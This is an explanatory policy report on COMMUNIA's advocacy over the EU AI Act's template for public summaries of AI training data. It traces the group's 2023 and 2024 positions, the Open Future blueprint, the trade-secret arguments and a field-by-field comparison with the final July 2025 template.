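# COMMUNIA and the EU template for public summaries of AI training data

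## What must AI providers disclose, and why did COMMUNIA take an interest?

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of the material used to train it. Such a model, for example a large language model, can do many different tasks and fit into many products. Its provider is the company or body that develops it and places it on the EU market. Providers must write the public summary on a template from the AI Office, the European Commission department that oversees the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission published the template on 24 July 2025, after a year of hearing from rightholders, AI companies, researchers and campaigners about what information it should require.

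COMMUNIA was one of the campaigners. It is an international association under Belgian law, and its *About* page states its mission as to "foster, strengthen and enrich the Public Domain". It uses "Public Domain" broadly, to include both works whose copyright has expired or never existed and the freedoms created by open licences and exceptions to copyright. The association grew out of a Commission-funded network of academics and activists, and Ermert and New (2011) reported its launch in Brussels that June in *New Brussels Lobbying Group Communia Works For A Stronger Public Domain*. It is still small. Its annual report for 2024 lists ten institutional members, nine individual members and three staff, and spending of about €365,000, most of it funded by the charitable fund Arcadia (COMMUNIA, 2025). In August 2025 it announced the re-election of its president, Paul Keller (COMMUNIA, 2025), who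 is also co-founder and policy director of Open Future, a separate organisation that would help write a model template of its own.

COMMUNIA wants exclusive copyright to cover less, whereas groups that represent authors, publishers and performers want more control over how others use their works. This puts COMMUNIA closer to AI companies on the central question in the dispute over AI training, which is whether a company may train a model on copyrighted works without asking. But COMMUNIA doesn't sell AI models, and it wants the companies to tell the public what they trained on.

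### The wording of Article 53(1)(d) and recital 107

The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the text as consolidated to 27 July 2026. Under Article 53(1)(d), a provider must draw up and publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", following the AI Office's template. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the article's documentation duties, but they must still publish this summary.

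The article does not define "sufficiently", but recital 107, a paragraph of the Act's preamble, offers guidance. Recitals help interpret an EU law but impose no duties of their own. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) reprints the recital and explains how the Commission interpreted it. The Commission considers detail sufficient when it serves the summary's purpose, so the template requires specifics only where somebody needs them to exercise a right meaningfully.

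The recital also says the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The Commission took comprehensive scope to mean covering every stage of training, from initial training on huge amounts of raw data to later fine-tuning, and every type of data, whether or not anyone holds rights in it. The summary need not cover documents that a finished model only looks up while answering a question, unless the model learns from them. To illustrate the level of detail, the recital gives the example of a provider who lists the main data collections and describes the other sources in prose. From this, and from the plain meaning of "summary", the Commission concluded that providers do not have to name individual works.

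The template must be simple and let providers answer "in narrative form". This suits lay readers and small companies with no compliance department, but a publisher looking for its own website would rather have a searchable table.

As for whom the summary is meant to help, the recital speaks of "parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders", who should be able to exercise and enforce their rights under EU law. The word "including" matters here, because the Commission read the group widely:

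- people whose personal data a provider may have scraped from the web or collected from conversations with a chatbot;
- companies that build on a model and need to judge how diverse its data are, so as to avoid discrimination;
- researchers who study a model's limits and possible harms;
- businesses that want to know whether a provider trained its model on the output of another one.

The recital also says that the summary should take "due account" of trade secrets, meaning valuable information that a company keeps confidential and the law protects. The binding text of Article 53(1)(d) contains no safeguard for them, unlike that of Article 53(1)(b), which covers the documentation that providers give to companies building on their models. This suggests that the AI Office should weigh confidentiality when it designs the form, and that providers have no general licence to leave parts of it blank.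 The Commission ties this weighing to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so the interest in confidentiality is not a weak one.

It is hard to see how one document could satisfy all of these phrases. A novelist who wants to enforce her copyright needs to know whether the training data contained her novel. She can learn this from a list of the main collections only if she can search them, which she may be able to do if they are public but not if they are private. A narrative description such as "publicly available web pages" can cover every source and still be useless to her. Yet the more a list of sources would help her, the more it would also help the provider's competitors, who would like to know where the good data came from.

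The AI Office can verify whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, and it can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it does not examine a model's training data work by work, and the Commission cites recital 108 for this. Rightholders have to do that themselves, so they depend heavily on what the template requires providers to reveal.

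### Text and data mining and the opt-out

COMMUNIA became interested in the subject through an exception to copyright. Training a model involves copying works, which normally requires the rightholder's permission. American courts can excuse copying without permission under the flexible doctrine of fair use. EU law instead has a list of specific exceptions, two of which cover text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content to find patterns, trends and correlations.

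The 2019 Copyright Directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, and COMMUNIA's *Policy paper #15 on using copyrighted works for teaching the machine* explains who can rely on each. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine any work they can lawfully access for the purpose of scientific research, and rightholders cannot object. Article 4 lets everyone else, including commercial AI developers, mine works they can lawfully access, unless the rightholder has opted out under Article 4(3) by expressly reserving the right "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means".

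COMMUNIA holds that these exceptions cover the training of generative models, and cites the Commission's reply to a parliamentary question in support. The AI Act also supports this reading, since it requires model providers to respect Article 4(3) reservations, which would be odd if Article 4 did not apply to them. Some rightholders still dispute the reading, as COMMUNIA acknowledged in its annual report.

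In its 2024 submission to the AI Office, COMMUNIA distinguished opt-out signals that apply to a whole web domain, such as robots.txt (a file of instructions to automated visitors), from identifiers that belong to a single work or file. Only whoever controls a domain can set the domain-wide signal, and that may not be the rightholder. For example, a photographer whose pictures appear on a newspaper's site depends on the newspaper to set it.

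Article 4 thus sets two conditions, lawful access and no opt-out, and normally only the provider has the facts needed to check them. Suppose an illustrator reserves her rights on her website in March and later suspects that a model was trained on her pictures. To judge whether the provider had lawful access, she has to know whether it got them from her site or from a pirate collection. To judge whether it respected her opt-out, she has to know which sites its crawler visited and whether it did so before or after she opted out. The model's images will rarely settle either point, so without disclosure she usually cannot tell whether opting out made any difference.

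Policy Paper #15 adds that disclosure also matters before a creator opts out. If she knows whether and how developers use her works, she can make an informed choice about opting out, perhaps to put herself in a position to negotiate a licence.

COMMUNIA also had its own stake in disclosure. It wants use without permission to remain the default, because nobody actively manages the rights in a large share of existing works, and developers could never clear them under an opt-in system. An opt-out is hard to defend against supporters of opt-in if no one can verify that developers respect it. COMMUNIA does not say this so bluntly, but its paper makes two connected recommendations, to keep the exceptions in Articles 3 and 4 and to add "a robust general transparency requirement" for developers of generative AI.

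### The copyright policy is a separate duty

Article 53(1)(c) separately requires providers to put in place a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and in particular to identify and respect opt-outs. The policy covers a company's conduct, such as which signals its crawlers read and what they do on finding one, while the public summary covers the content that went into a particular model. Article 53(1)(d) requires providers to publish the summary, whereas the text of Article 53(1)(c) requires only that a policy exist. A rightholder gains most from having both, because without the summary she cannot check whether the provider follows its policy, and without the policy she might learn that a crawler visited her site but not whether it was built to detect her opt-out.

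Different instruments spell out the two duties. The Code of Practice, published in its final version on 10 July 2025, covers the copyright policy and is a voluntary way for providers to show that they meet their obligations under the Act. The European Commission explains in its questions and answers that the template for the public summary is mandatory and is the only guidance on that summary. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the code. Although Meta had not signed, according to Soares, it must still publish a public summary.

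### What COMMUNIA wanted in 2023

COMMUNIA published Policy Paper #15 while the Act was still under negotiation, introducing it in the post *Using Copyrighted Works for Teaching the Machine* on 26 April 2023. In the paper, COMMUNIA asked that providers disclose "the use of all materials used as training data" in a reasonable and proportionate manner, and that creators be able to learn which of their works had been used in training. The paper did not specify how to do this for billions of items.

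By the autumn COMMUNIA had become more specific and more modest. It published its *Statement on Transparency in the AI Act* (2023) on 23 October, a day before a trilogue, a closed negotiation between Parliament, Council and Commission. COMMUNIA presented the statement as a joint text with Wikimedia Europe and Creative Commons, the organisation behind the open licences of that name. The Copyright Society's *CC and Communia Statement on Transparency in the EU AI Act*, a repost of Creative Commons' version, lists the signatories as Creative Commons, COMMUNIA, the Italian chapter of Creative Commons and the Polish foundation Centrum Cyfrowe, but not Wikimedia Europe. Some of these groups overlap. Centrum Cyfrowe's *Statement on Transparency in the AI Act* describes the foundation as a member of both Creative Commons and COMMUNIA.

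The signatories wanted transparency about all training data, "not only on training data that is protected by copyright". They also wanted lighter burdens on small and non-commercial developers and on open-source models, because they feared that only large companies could afford to comply. They said developers should not have to "literally list out every item in the training content", which they thought impractical and unnecessary for checking opt-outs.

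In a post of 7 November, after the trilogue, COMMUNIA turned this into a proposal. Parliament's draft had required a "sufficiently detailed summary" of copyrighted training data only. COMMUNIA objected to the limit as arbitrary and perhaps technically unworkable, and welcomed the Spanish Council presidency's move to drop it. It also objected that "sufficiently detailed summary" was too vague for anyone to be sure what it required. It wanted providers to explain their copyright compliance policy in detail instead, including which websites and other sources they had taken data from and which opt-out protocols they had respected. An independent and accountable AI board or office would decide how detailed the information had to be.

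COMMUNIA opposed itemised lists partly because of the quantity of data and partly because, it claimed, they would add nothing to checks on lawful access and opt-outs. That claim is more convincing for signals that cover a whole domain than for identifiers attached to a single file. If a site's robots.txt file barred AI crawlers and the site is on the provider's list, the owner can start asking questions, provided she also knows when the site was crawled. But an image with its own opt-out may appear on hundreds of sites, and a list of sites does not show whether the provider copied that image or ignored its opt-out. Such a list also does not fully deliver what Policy Paper #15 had promised creators in April.

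Creators' organisations asked for much more than COMMUNIA did. *Europe’s creative community urges*, a joint statement on the website of the music creators' council CIAM, called for "maximum transparency on training data". Agence Europe's *AI Act, fifteen creative industry organisations want stricter provisions on system transparency* reported a 23 November appeal by some fifteen groups of journalists, translators, scriptwriters and songwriters, who wanted the Act to make companies prove that they had trained their AI lawfully. COMMUNIA asked only for the information that others would need to check this.

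The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. COMMUNIA read leaked versions of the text and was pleased on the whole. The text required a summary covering all training data and, separately, a copyright policy. It kept the phrase "sufficiently detailed summary", but COMMUNIA thought a template from the AI Office could remove some of its vagueness. COMMUNIA still wanted conditional access to datasets closed to the public, for instance through a data trust, so that someone could confirm legal compliance.

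COMMUNIA had proposed a single obligation, with the list of websites included in the compliance policy. The Act separated the policy from the summary and mentioned websites in neither, so whoever wrote the template would decide whether providers had to name the sites they scraped.

### The timetable

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Two days earlier, the AI Office had opened a consultation, which ran until 18 September and drew more than 430 responses, including COMMUNIA's. The AI Office showed stakeholders a draft outline of the template on 17 January 2025, and 111 of them commented before the Commission published the final version that July. Providers have had to publish a summary since 2 August 2025. The AI Office has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*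 (2026) confirmed. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, including those that set off the debate in 2023.

These dates did not change when the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the obligations for high-risk AI systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* still gives 2 August 2025 as the starting date for the chapter on general-purpose models and 2 August 2027 as the deadline for older models.

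## What did COMMUNIA ask for in 2024, and what did it take from Open Future?

COMMUNIA sent its answers to the AI Office on 16 September 2024, two days before the consultation closed. The completed form, COMMUNIA's *Multi-stakeholder Consultation Future-Proof AI Act* (2024), is terse because respondents had 700 characters for each comment. COMMUNIA gave a fuller account in a blog post on 17 September. Questions 5 and 6 covered providers' copyright policies, and questions 7 to 9 covered the public summary. On the summary, COMMUNIA drew heavily on a policy brief that Open Future had published in June with the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser.

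### The submission

In answer 7, COMMUNIA asked that providers list the primary datasets and describe the other data sources they had used, at every stage of training. It wanted enough technical detail to serve creators, users, researchers and people whose personal data might be in the training material. It thought that freedom of expression, research rights and privacy justified disclosure, as well as copyright.

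The blog post was more specific. For each data source, COMMUNIA wanted to know the type and nature of the data, when the provider had collected it, and the cut-off date for opt-outs. For scraped data, it also wanted providers to explain their crawling method and list the top domains, presumably weighted by how much each contributed. For licensed data, it wanted them to name the licensor and state whether the licence is exclusive.

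The cut-off date is the day training starts. In COMMUNIA's view, a provider must remove a work from its datasets if the rightholder opts out before then, whereas a later opt-out only keeps the work out of future models. Suppose a provider copied the illustrator's pictures in January and she opted out in March. If training began in May, the provider should have removed her pictures first. If it began in February, she can keep them out of the next model but not this one. She needs the date to know which applies, and a provider could easily publish it. The date is less clear for a model trained in stages over many months, and COMMUNIA did not specify which stage would count.

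In its comment on question 8, COMMUNIA focused on the people who use AI systems. Some companies filter a model's output to stop it from reproducing copyrighted works. These filters detect a work but not its context, so they often block lawful quotations and parodies. COMMUNIA knew this problem from the debates over Article 17 of the Copyright Directive, which makes large platforms liable for what their users upload. If a company provides both the model and the finished system, COMMUNIA wanted the summary to describe how the company protects users from wrongful blocking.

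This request is hard to reconcile with the Act, because the summary is about training content and an output filter is not training content. COMMUNIA had some reason to make it, since the AI Office had listed measures against risks such as illegal or harmful output among the options under question 8. But the safeguards fit better in the copyright policy, and COMMUNIA had also asked for them there, in answer 5.

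### The June brief and its blueprint

Open Future is a think tank that works for open access to knowledge and culture. Its brief with Mozilla had two aims, to establish who has a legitimate interest in training data and to offer the AI Office a blueprint for the template. Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024), in *Sufficiently detailed*, took a wide view of these interests, as the Commission later did, and gave several reasons:

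- People have rights to see, correct and delete their personal data, but cannot use them without knowing that a provider holds the data. Some providers had claimed that they could not identify it, although researchers had already built search indexes over large training collections.
- Researchers need to know what went into a model in order to replicate results and trace harmful behaviour to its source.
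- A bias in one general-purpose model can spread to every product that other companies build on it, and victims of discrimination need evidence to seek redress.
- Secrecy about data helps large companies to obtain favourable licensing deals and makes it harder for small ones to find good sources.
- Consumers, and parents of children who use AI products, have reason to ask what errors or harmful material a model may have absorbed.

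Some of these interests support disclosure better than others. Recital 107 is about exercising and enforcing rights under EU law, which fits a request to delete personal data better than a researcher's wish to replicate an experiment. Warso and colleagues conceded that the right to science does not oblige private companies to share training data, and relied instead on the state's duty to create conditions in which scientists can work.

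The blueprint has four parts. The first covers general information, mainly the total size of the training data. The second, which is the most important, covers data sources and datasets. The third covers the diversity of the data, and the fourth covers how the provider processed it, including filtering, sampling and labelling by human workers.

For scraped data, the blueprint calls for a weighted list of "the top 5 percent or 100 000 domains" for each type of data, such as text or images. *EU Training Data Transparency*, a blog post from the AI company Hugging Face whose author had contributed to the blueprint, explains the reasoning using FineWeb, a public dataset of text from about 4 million domains. The top 1,000 domains supply 13% of its pages, and the top 10,000 supply 28%. A fairly short list can therefore give a good idea of what kind of text a model learned from. Readers can look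 up the sites themselves, so the provider doesn't have to guess what they want to know.

By the same figures, nearly three quarters of FineWeb's pages come from outside the top 10,000 domains. A list of the top 100,000 would cover more of them, but an illustrator with a small personal website might still not find it listed. The blueprint also lacks a rule for choosing between its two thresholds. For FineWeb, the 5% threshold would mean listing 200,000 domains, twice as many as the 100,000 threshold.

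Version 2.0 appeared on 19 September, the day after the consultation closed, and followed a workshop with experts from industry, universities and civil society. *Sufficiently detailed summary* (Warso, Keller and Gahntz, 2024) described the link between sources and datasets as one of the main changes. The June version let a provider report in one place that it had scraped the web and in another that it had used a certain dataset, without connecting the two. The new version would require providers to give the sources of each dataset, including the parts of a composite dataset.

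*Blueprint of the template for the summary of content* (Warso, Gahntz and Keller, 2024) also added the names of crawlers, which a site owner could look for in her server logs, and a separate entry for synthetic data, meaning data the provider generated artificially. It dropped a question about ethical review, asked for estimates of diversity only "where feasible", and kept the same thresholds for domains.

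### How closely COMMUNIA followed the brief

COMMUNIA cited the June brief under answers 7 and 8, and often used nearly the same wording. Recital 107 refers to "main data collections or sets", but COMMUNIA and the brief both use "primary" instead of "main". Both call for "sufficient technical detail" to inform "all relevant stakeholders", and both refer to the categories of rights that "justify access" to the information. The table compares their requests.

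| Subject | Warso and colleagues, June 2024 | COMMUNIA, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | All datasets, each with its share of the training data, owner, type, language and purpose | The primary datasets |
| Other sources | Origin of all data, with details for each kind of source | A description of all other sources |
| Dates | Date range of the data from each source | Time of collection for each source |
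| Scraped data | Crawling method; top 5% or 100,000 domains for each type of data | Crawling method; top domains, with no number |
| Licensed data | Third-party source, licence and exclusivity | Licensor and exclusivity |
| Opt-outs | Measures to respect them | Measures to respect them, and a cut-off date |
| Personal data | Legal basis and anonymisation | No specific request |
| Diversity | Proportions, and steps to make the data representative | No specific request |
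| Processing | Filtering, sampling, annotation and labelling | No specific request |
| Users' rights | No request | Safeguards against wrongful blocking |

COMMUNIA took its general principles from the main text of the brief and only a few items from the blueprint in the annex. The form's 700-character limit was one reason, but the blog post had no such limit and leaves out the same things. The form also had tick boxes for diversity, percentages and legal basis, so COMMUNIA may have supported some of these without writing about them. In the post, it called its approach "proportionate, realistic, and practical", which fits its concern in 2023 about the burden on small developers.

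COMMUNIA's most serious omission was the number of domains to be listed. A provider could meet a request for the "top domains" by naming ten, and the value of such a list to a small publisher depends almost entirely on its length. Open Future and Mozilla had proposed a number that the AI Office could adopt or negotiate down, whereas COMMUNIA left the number to the AI Office.

In its blog post, COMMUNIA argued that an opt-out should not affect a finished model, assuming that the model stores no copies of the works. That assumption conflicts with the brief, in which Warso and colleagues treated it as well established that models can memorise and reproduce training data. If a model has memorised the illustrator's pictures, the assumption is wrong in her case, and the cut-off date may not settle her claim.

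The two organisations also had people in common. Paul Keller co-wrote the brief, and re:publica's *Paul Keller*, a conference biography from 2024, lists his posts at both. Alek Tarkowski, who founded Open Future with Keller in 2020, had also co-founded COMMUNIA, according to his *About me* page. This does not make them one organisation. The form names Teresa Nobre, not Keller, as COMMUNIA's representative, and COMMUNIA's *Members* page warns against reading individual members' jobs as formal ties between organisations. But because of this overlap, COMMUNIA's support is weak evidence that the blueprint had convinced anyone outside the circle that produced it.

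### Can trade secrets justify withholding the information?

Question 9 asked what information would be unnecessary or disproportionate to disclose. COMMUNIA replied that business confidentiality and trade secrets should not prevent disclosure of anything it had identified in answers 5 to 8. In June, Warso and colleagues had rejected trade secrets only as a "blanket justification" for withholding information. COMMUNIA asked for less information than Open Future did, but allowed no exceptions for confidentiality or trade secrets.

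AI companies wanted to limit the detail in the summaries, according to the consultation results that the European AI Office presented in January 2025 in its slides, *Template for summary of training data* (2025). They warned that too much detail could create security vulnerabilities and harm their competitive position, and they wanted trade secrets to be interpreted broadly. They opposed disclosing individual works or web addresses, the exact composition of the data or percentages, specific data processing methods, model architecture and legal advice. The AI Office grouped rightholders and NGOs together as wanting work-by-work disclosure of all sources. That description does not really fit COMMUNIA, which had argued against itemised lists in 2023.

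The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include leading AI developers, proposed its own template that January. Companies would disclose the types of data, the main sources, and how they selected and used the data. The first principle in CCIA's *AI Transparency* (2025) is that transparency must not compromise model safety or the confidential information of providers and third parties. An earlier CCIA paper, which Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) quotes, went further, calling for trade secrets to be "safeguarded at all costs".

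Open Future answered with a two-step test based on the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive. The first step is to decide whether the information is a trade secret. If it is, the second step is to decide whether a public interest in disclosure outweighs the secrecy. Information is a trade secret only if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect it. Open Future argued that data from public websites and repositories is not secret, and that even where a dataset is secret, a summary does not allow anyone to reconstruct it.

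Most of COMMUNIA's requests pass the first step easily. A competitor would learn almost nothing from a collection date or an opt-out cut-off date. COMMUNIA wanted domains rather than the addresses of individual pages, and in its written answers it did not ask for the filtering methods or the percentage for each dataset that the blueprint required. Its refusal to allow exceptions is easier to defend because its list is short.

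Requiring disclosure of crawling methods is harder to defend. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, doubt that large collections of public material qualify as trade secrets, but think the instructions for finding and selecting the material might. The blueprint calls for this kind of information, including the criteria for choosing a crawler's starting pages and the links it follows. COMMUNIA asked only for "information about the crawling methodology", which could mean a general description or the full instructions.

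Margoni and King add that a rival who saw the resulting datasets could only guess at the method behind them, because different filters can produce similar collections. This reassures a provider who wants to protect its method, but less so if a long weighted list of domains would let the rival copy the result without knowing the method.

Licensors, such as publishers, may have their own reasons for keeping a deal confidential. Margoni and King propose showing the public only categories of licensed collections, which is less than COMMUNIA wanted. They also accept that some specialised private datasets can be real secrets, such as annotated medical images, industrial schematics or logs of how people use a company's product.

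Two of Open Future's arguments are in some tension. It doubted that summary information has much commercial value, yet it also recommended disclosure as a way for start-ups to find and license good data. Information that helps a start-up compete is likely to be valuable to the company that keeps it secret. Open Future conceded that some summary information would be valuable to competitors, so its case for disclosing those items has to rest on the public interest.

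The AI Office did not record how a list of sources would make a model less secure. One possible risk is that attackers who know which websites a crawler visits most could plant misleading text on them. That would justify caution about naming domains, but hardly about disclosing dates or opt-out measures.

The second step favours disclosure, because Article 1(2)(b) of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive leaves intact any rules that require companies to disclose information to the public, "including trade secrets", for reasons of public interest. Margoni and King point out that Article 3(2) also makes disclosure lawful where EU law requires it. A provider therefore cannot use the directive to justify leaving a mandatory field of the template blank.

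But the directive does not settle which fields should be mandatory. The AI Office has to decide that, taking "due account" of trade secrets under recital 107. CCIA's call to protect them "at all costs" is incompatible with this, since it would leave the Office nothing to weigh. COMMUNIA's answer 9 errs the other way by giving secrecy no weight once an item is on its list. That may be reasonable for a date, but COMMUNIA did not give the argument it needed for crawling methods and the names of licensors.

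The case law suggests a compromise between these positions. In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, a credit-scoring company had cited trade secrets when it refused to explain fully how it had used a person's data. Margoni and King report that the EU's Court of Justice required the company to at least give the disputed information to an authority or court, which then weighs the interests case by case. The judgment concerned data protection, not the AI Act, but they think its reasoning also applies to the Act. Under their reading, providers would have to prove each claim of secrecy to the AI Office or a national authority, and would still have to publish an understandable general description even if the claim succeeded.

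Others have also warned against all-or-nothing rules. In *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, Keller (not COMMUNIA's president) and Aplin argue that exempting whole areas of public interest from trade-secret law would probably cause uncertainty and be ineffective. According to a 2025 post on the Oxford Law Blogs, publication risks reverse engineering and competitive harm, whereas regulators can examine the same information under a duty of secrecy.

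Confidential review would help the illustrator less. An official could confirm that a provider's claim of secrecy is genuine, but the illustrator still would not know whether her site was on the list. She would need some form of controlled access herself. COMMUNIA had suggested a data trust for this in 2023 but did not repeat the idea in its answers on the summary, so it offered the AI Office no fallback for cases where a provider's claim of secrecy was justified.

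## How much of what COMMUNIA wanted is in the July 2025 template?

On 17 January 2025 the European AI Office showed its draft outline to the working group discussing copyright for the Code of Practice. The Office wanted providers to "disclose the ingredients but not the secret recipe", meaning they would reveal where their data came from but not how they had selected and mixed it. The outline had three parts: general model information, data sources, and data processing.

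### The draft outline and its critics

COMMUNIA had left the length of the lists to the AI Office, which now proposed cutoffs. A provider would name a public dataset only if it made up more than 5% of the data in that category, and the same threshold applied to private datasets acquired from third parties other than rightholders. For scraped data, the provider would list the top 10% of domain names for each type of data, such as text or images. Small and medium-sized firms would list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever was lower, for all types together. This lighter rule would not apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most advanced models.

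The outline also required the total amount of each type of data from each kind of source. A reader could have worked out how much of a model's text the provider had scraped and how much it had licensed.

Open Future's *Our feedback on the first outline for the AI training data template* (2025), written with Mozilla, welcomed parts of the outline but objected to its 5% threshold for datasets. A provider could split a large dataset such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by language or domain ending (.be, .com) until every piece fell below the threshold. Nobody could detect this without a full list for comparison.

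A single threshold would also leave text under-reported, because text takes up much less space than video. If a provider used 99 terabytes of public video datasets and a single one-terabyte public text dataset, the text dataset would be 1% of the total, and the provider would not have to name it. The outline measured text in tokens or bytes and video in minutes, so it isn't clear how a provider would have calculated 5% of a mixed category.

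Open Future and Mozilla wanted a list of all datasets or, failing that, much lower thresholds. They also asked for the date range of every source and more information about filtering and anonymisation. In the third part of the outline, providers would describe how they removed "unwanted" content, and Open Future objected that providers could decide what "unwanted" meant.

COMMUNIA's blog post *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (4 April 2025) described wide disagreement among the AI Office's respondents. Civil society groups and rightholders wanted complete lists of domains and datasets. Providers opposed naming any scraped domains and wanted to decide which datasets counted as "main" or "large".

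COMMUNIA reported the demand for complete lists with evident sympathy, but it had not made that demand in September 2024. It had asked instead for the primary datasets and the top domains, which is much closer to the outline than to complete lists. It may have changed its mind, or it may only have been reporting what its allies wanted.

COMMUNIA does not appear to have published any comments of its own on the outline. On 15 January, two days before the AI Office presented the outline, COMMUNIA (2025) answered a survey on the second draft of the Code of Practice, but that survey excluded the public summary. Its answers show that it also wanted providers to publish the names of all their crawlers, the piracy sites they excluded from crawling, and the opt-out solutions they honoured, with the date they began honouring each one.

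The second draft of the Code committed providers to publishing some of this. The third draft only encouraged them to do so, and the final Code kept that approach, which COMMUNIA (2025) called "a missed opportunity". That left the template as the only instrument that could require every provider to tell the public about its crawlers and how it treats opt-outs.

### The final template, field by field

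The Commission published the template only nine days before providers had to start using it. The law firm Slaughter and May observed in *Just in time! EU AI Office publishes template* that it largely follows the structure of the outline. The details changed a good deal, however. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) noted in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that the final drafting took place in private and that they could not establish why the Commission had chosen some fields and not others, even though Gahntz had co-written the blueprint.

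The general information is vaguer than in the outline. Instead of a number of tokens (the small units developers divide text into), a provider ticks one of three ranges: under 1 billion, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. Within the middle range, one model's training data can be up to 10,000 times the size of another's. The provider gives these ranges for the training data as a whole, and no longer for each kind of source, because the European Commission decided not to require the "exact mix and composition" of the data. The provider must also state the month it last acquired data and describe the languages covered.

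For public datasets, the Commission lowered the threshold to 3% and now applies it separately to each type of data. A provider must name and link to any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data it used of that type (text, images, video or audio). It measures each dataset after filtering and may not split one to avoid reporting it. These changes address both of Open Future's objections to the threshold, but not its request for a full list. If a provider's public text data came from forty datasets of equal size, each would be 2.5% of the total, so the provider would only have to describe their content in general terms and would not have to name any of them.

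In the section on licensed data, a provider only states whether it has concluded commercial licences with rightholders or their representatives, and ticks the types of data they cover. The Commission's reason for requiring so little is that the rightholders are parties to the agreements and already know about them. This is true of a publisher that negotiated its own deal, but less true of an illustrator whose agency licensed thousands of pictures at once, since she may never have seen the contract. The European Commission's *General FAQ* promises rightholders "detailed descriptions of both public and private datasets", but the tick boxes for licensed data give little detail.

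Providers have to name other private datasets, such as those bought from a data broker, only if the datasets are already publicly known or the provider wants to make them known. Otherwise, a general description of the content is enough. The outline had proposed listing private datasets above 5%, with unique identifiers where available. The final rule protects secrets more directly, because a provider doesn't have to name a dataset whose purchase it has kept secret.

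Scraped data gets the most detailed treatment. A provider must give:

- the names and purposes of its crawlers;
- a general description of how they behave, for example whether they respect robots.txt and paywalls;
- the months in which collection began and ended;
- a comprehensive description of the content and the kinds of website;
- the top 10% of all domain names, ranked by the amount of content scraped.

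Small and medium-sized firms may again list 5% of domains or 1,000, whichever is lower, so a firm that scrapes more than 20,000 domains only has to list 1,000. The Commission dropped the outline's exception for models with systemic risk, so smaller firms with such models can now use this lighter rule too.

The template doesn't make clear how providers should compile the domain list. The outline would have required the top 10% of domains for each type of data, whereas the template requires a list that is "representative" across all types. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, pointed out that this could mean one list per type or a single combined list, and that the Commission had not explained how to measure size. He thought the vagueness might encourage companies to disclose less. If a provider ranks all domains together by bytes, video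 sites could crowd text sites out of the list. Open Future had identified the same problem with datasets, where the Commission fixed it, but the Commission did not fix it for domains.

The list also covers only domains that the provider or someone acting for it scraped. If the provider used a ready-made copy of the web such as Common Crawl, it reports that as a public dataset and does not have to list the domains it contains. The blueprint would have required a list of domains for such datasets too.

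For user data, the provider says whether it trained on people's conversations with its models or on data from its other services, and describes those services in general terms. For synthetic data, it names any model on the market whose output it used for training. If it used an unreleased model, it must describe that model, including its training data where this is known and relevant to someone's rights. Otherwise a company could train a private model on scraped novels, train its public model on the private one's output, and report only synthetic data. Data from any other source, including books the provider scanned itself, goes into a narrative description.

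In the last part, the provider describes how it respected opt-outs, including the protocols that it or its data suppliers honoured. The outline had a separate item on finding and removing opted-out works after collection. The final version drops that item and refers to respecting opt-outs "before and during data collection". The provider must also describe in general terms how it avoided or removed illegal content, but does not have to reveal trade secrets or internal practices. "Illegal" replaces "unwanted", which leaves companies less room to choose their own definition.

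The Commission recommends that providers say, "upon request", whether they scraped a particular domain left off their list and trained on protected content from it. Rightholders and anyone else with a legitimate interest could ask. This would be very useful to small creators, but it is voluntary. The recommendation appears in the Explanatory Notice, and the form has no field for it.

### COMMUNIA's requests beside the template

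The template fully meets three of the twelve requests below, partly meets six and leaves out three.

| COMMUNIA's request in 2024 | July 2025 template | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cover all stages of training | Everything from initial training to fine-tuning | Met |
| List the primary datasets | Public datasets above 3% for a type of data; private ones only if publicly known | Partly met |
| Describe all other sources | Narrative descriptions, but only tick boxes for licensed data | Partly met |
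| Type and nature of data for each source | Type for most sources; nature mainly for public, private and scraped data | Partly met |
| Time of collection for each source | Months for scraped data; approximate dates for public datasets, if known; optional or absent for the rest | Partly met |
| Opt-out cut-off date | No field | Not met |
| Crawling method | Names, purposes and general behaviour of crawlers | Met |
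| Weighted list of top domains | Top 10%, or less for small firms, without weights | Partly met |
| Licensor and exclusivity of licences | No field | Not met |
| Measures to respect opt-outs | Description, including protocols honoured | Met |
| Safeguards against wrongful blocking | No required field | Not met |
| No withholding of these items as trade secrets | No general exemption for providers, but the Commission left out some items to protect secrets | Partly met |

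Some of these verdicts are debatable. The template meets the request on crawling if COMMUNIA wanted just a general description, but only partly meets it if COMMUNIA wanted the full instructions, which the blueprint called for. The template also has an optional field where a provider can describe safeguards against wrongful blocking.

The missing cut-off date matters more, because under the rule COMMUNIA had proposed, it determines whether a provider must remove an opted-out work. The template gives the illustrator the scraping period and the date the model went on the market. If she opted out before scraping began, the provider should not have collected her pictures from her site. If she opted out after the model was released, she was too late for that model. If she opted out in between, she cannot tell whether the provider had to remove her work, and the provider does not have to say whether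 it removes works after collecting them.

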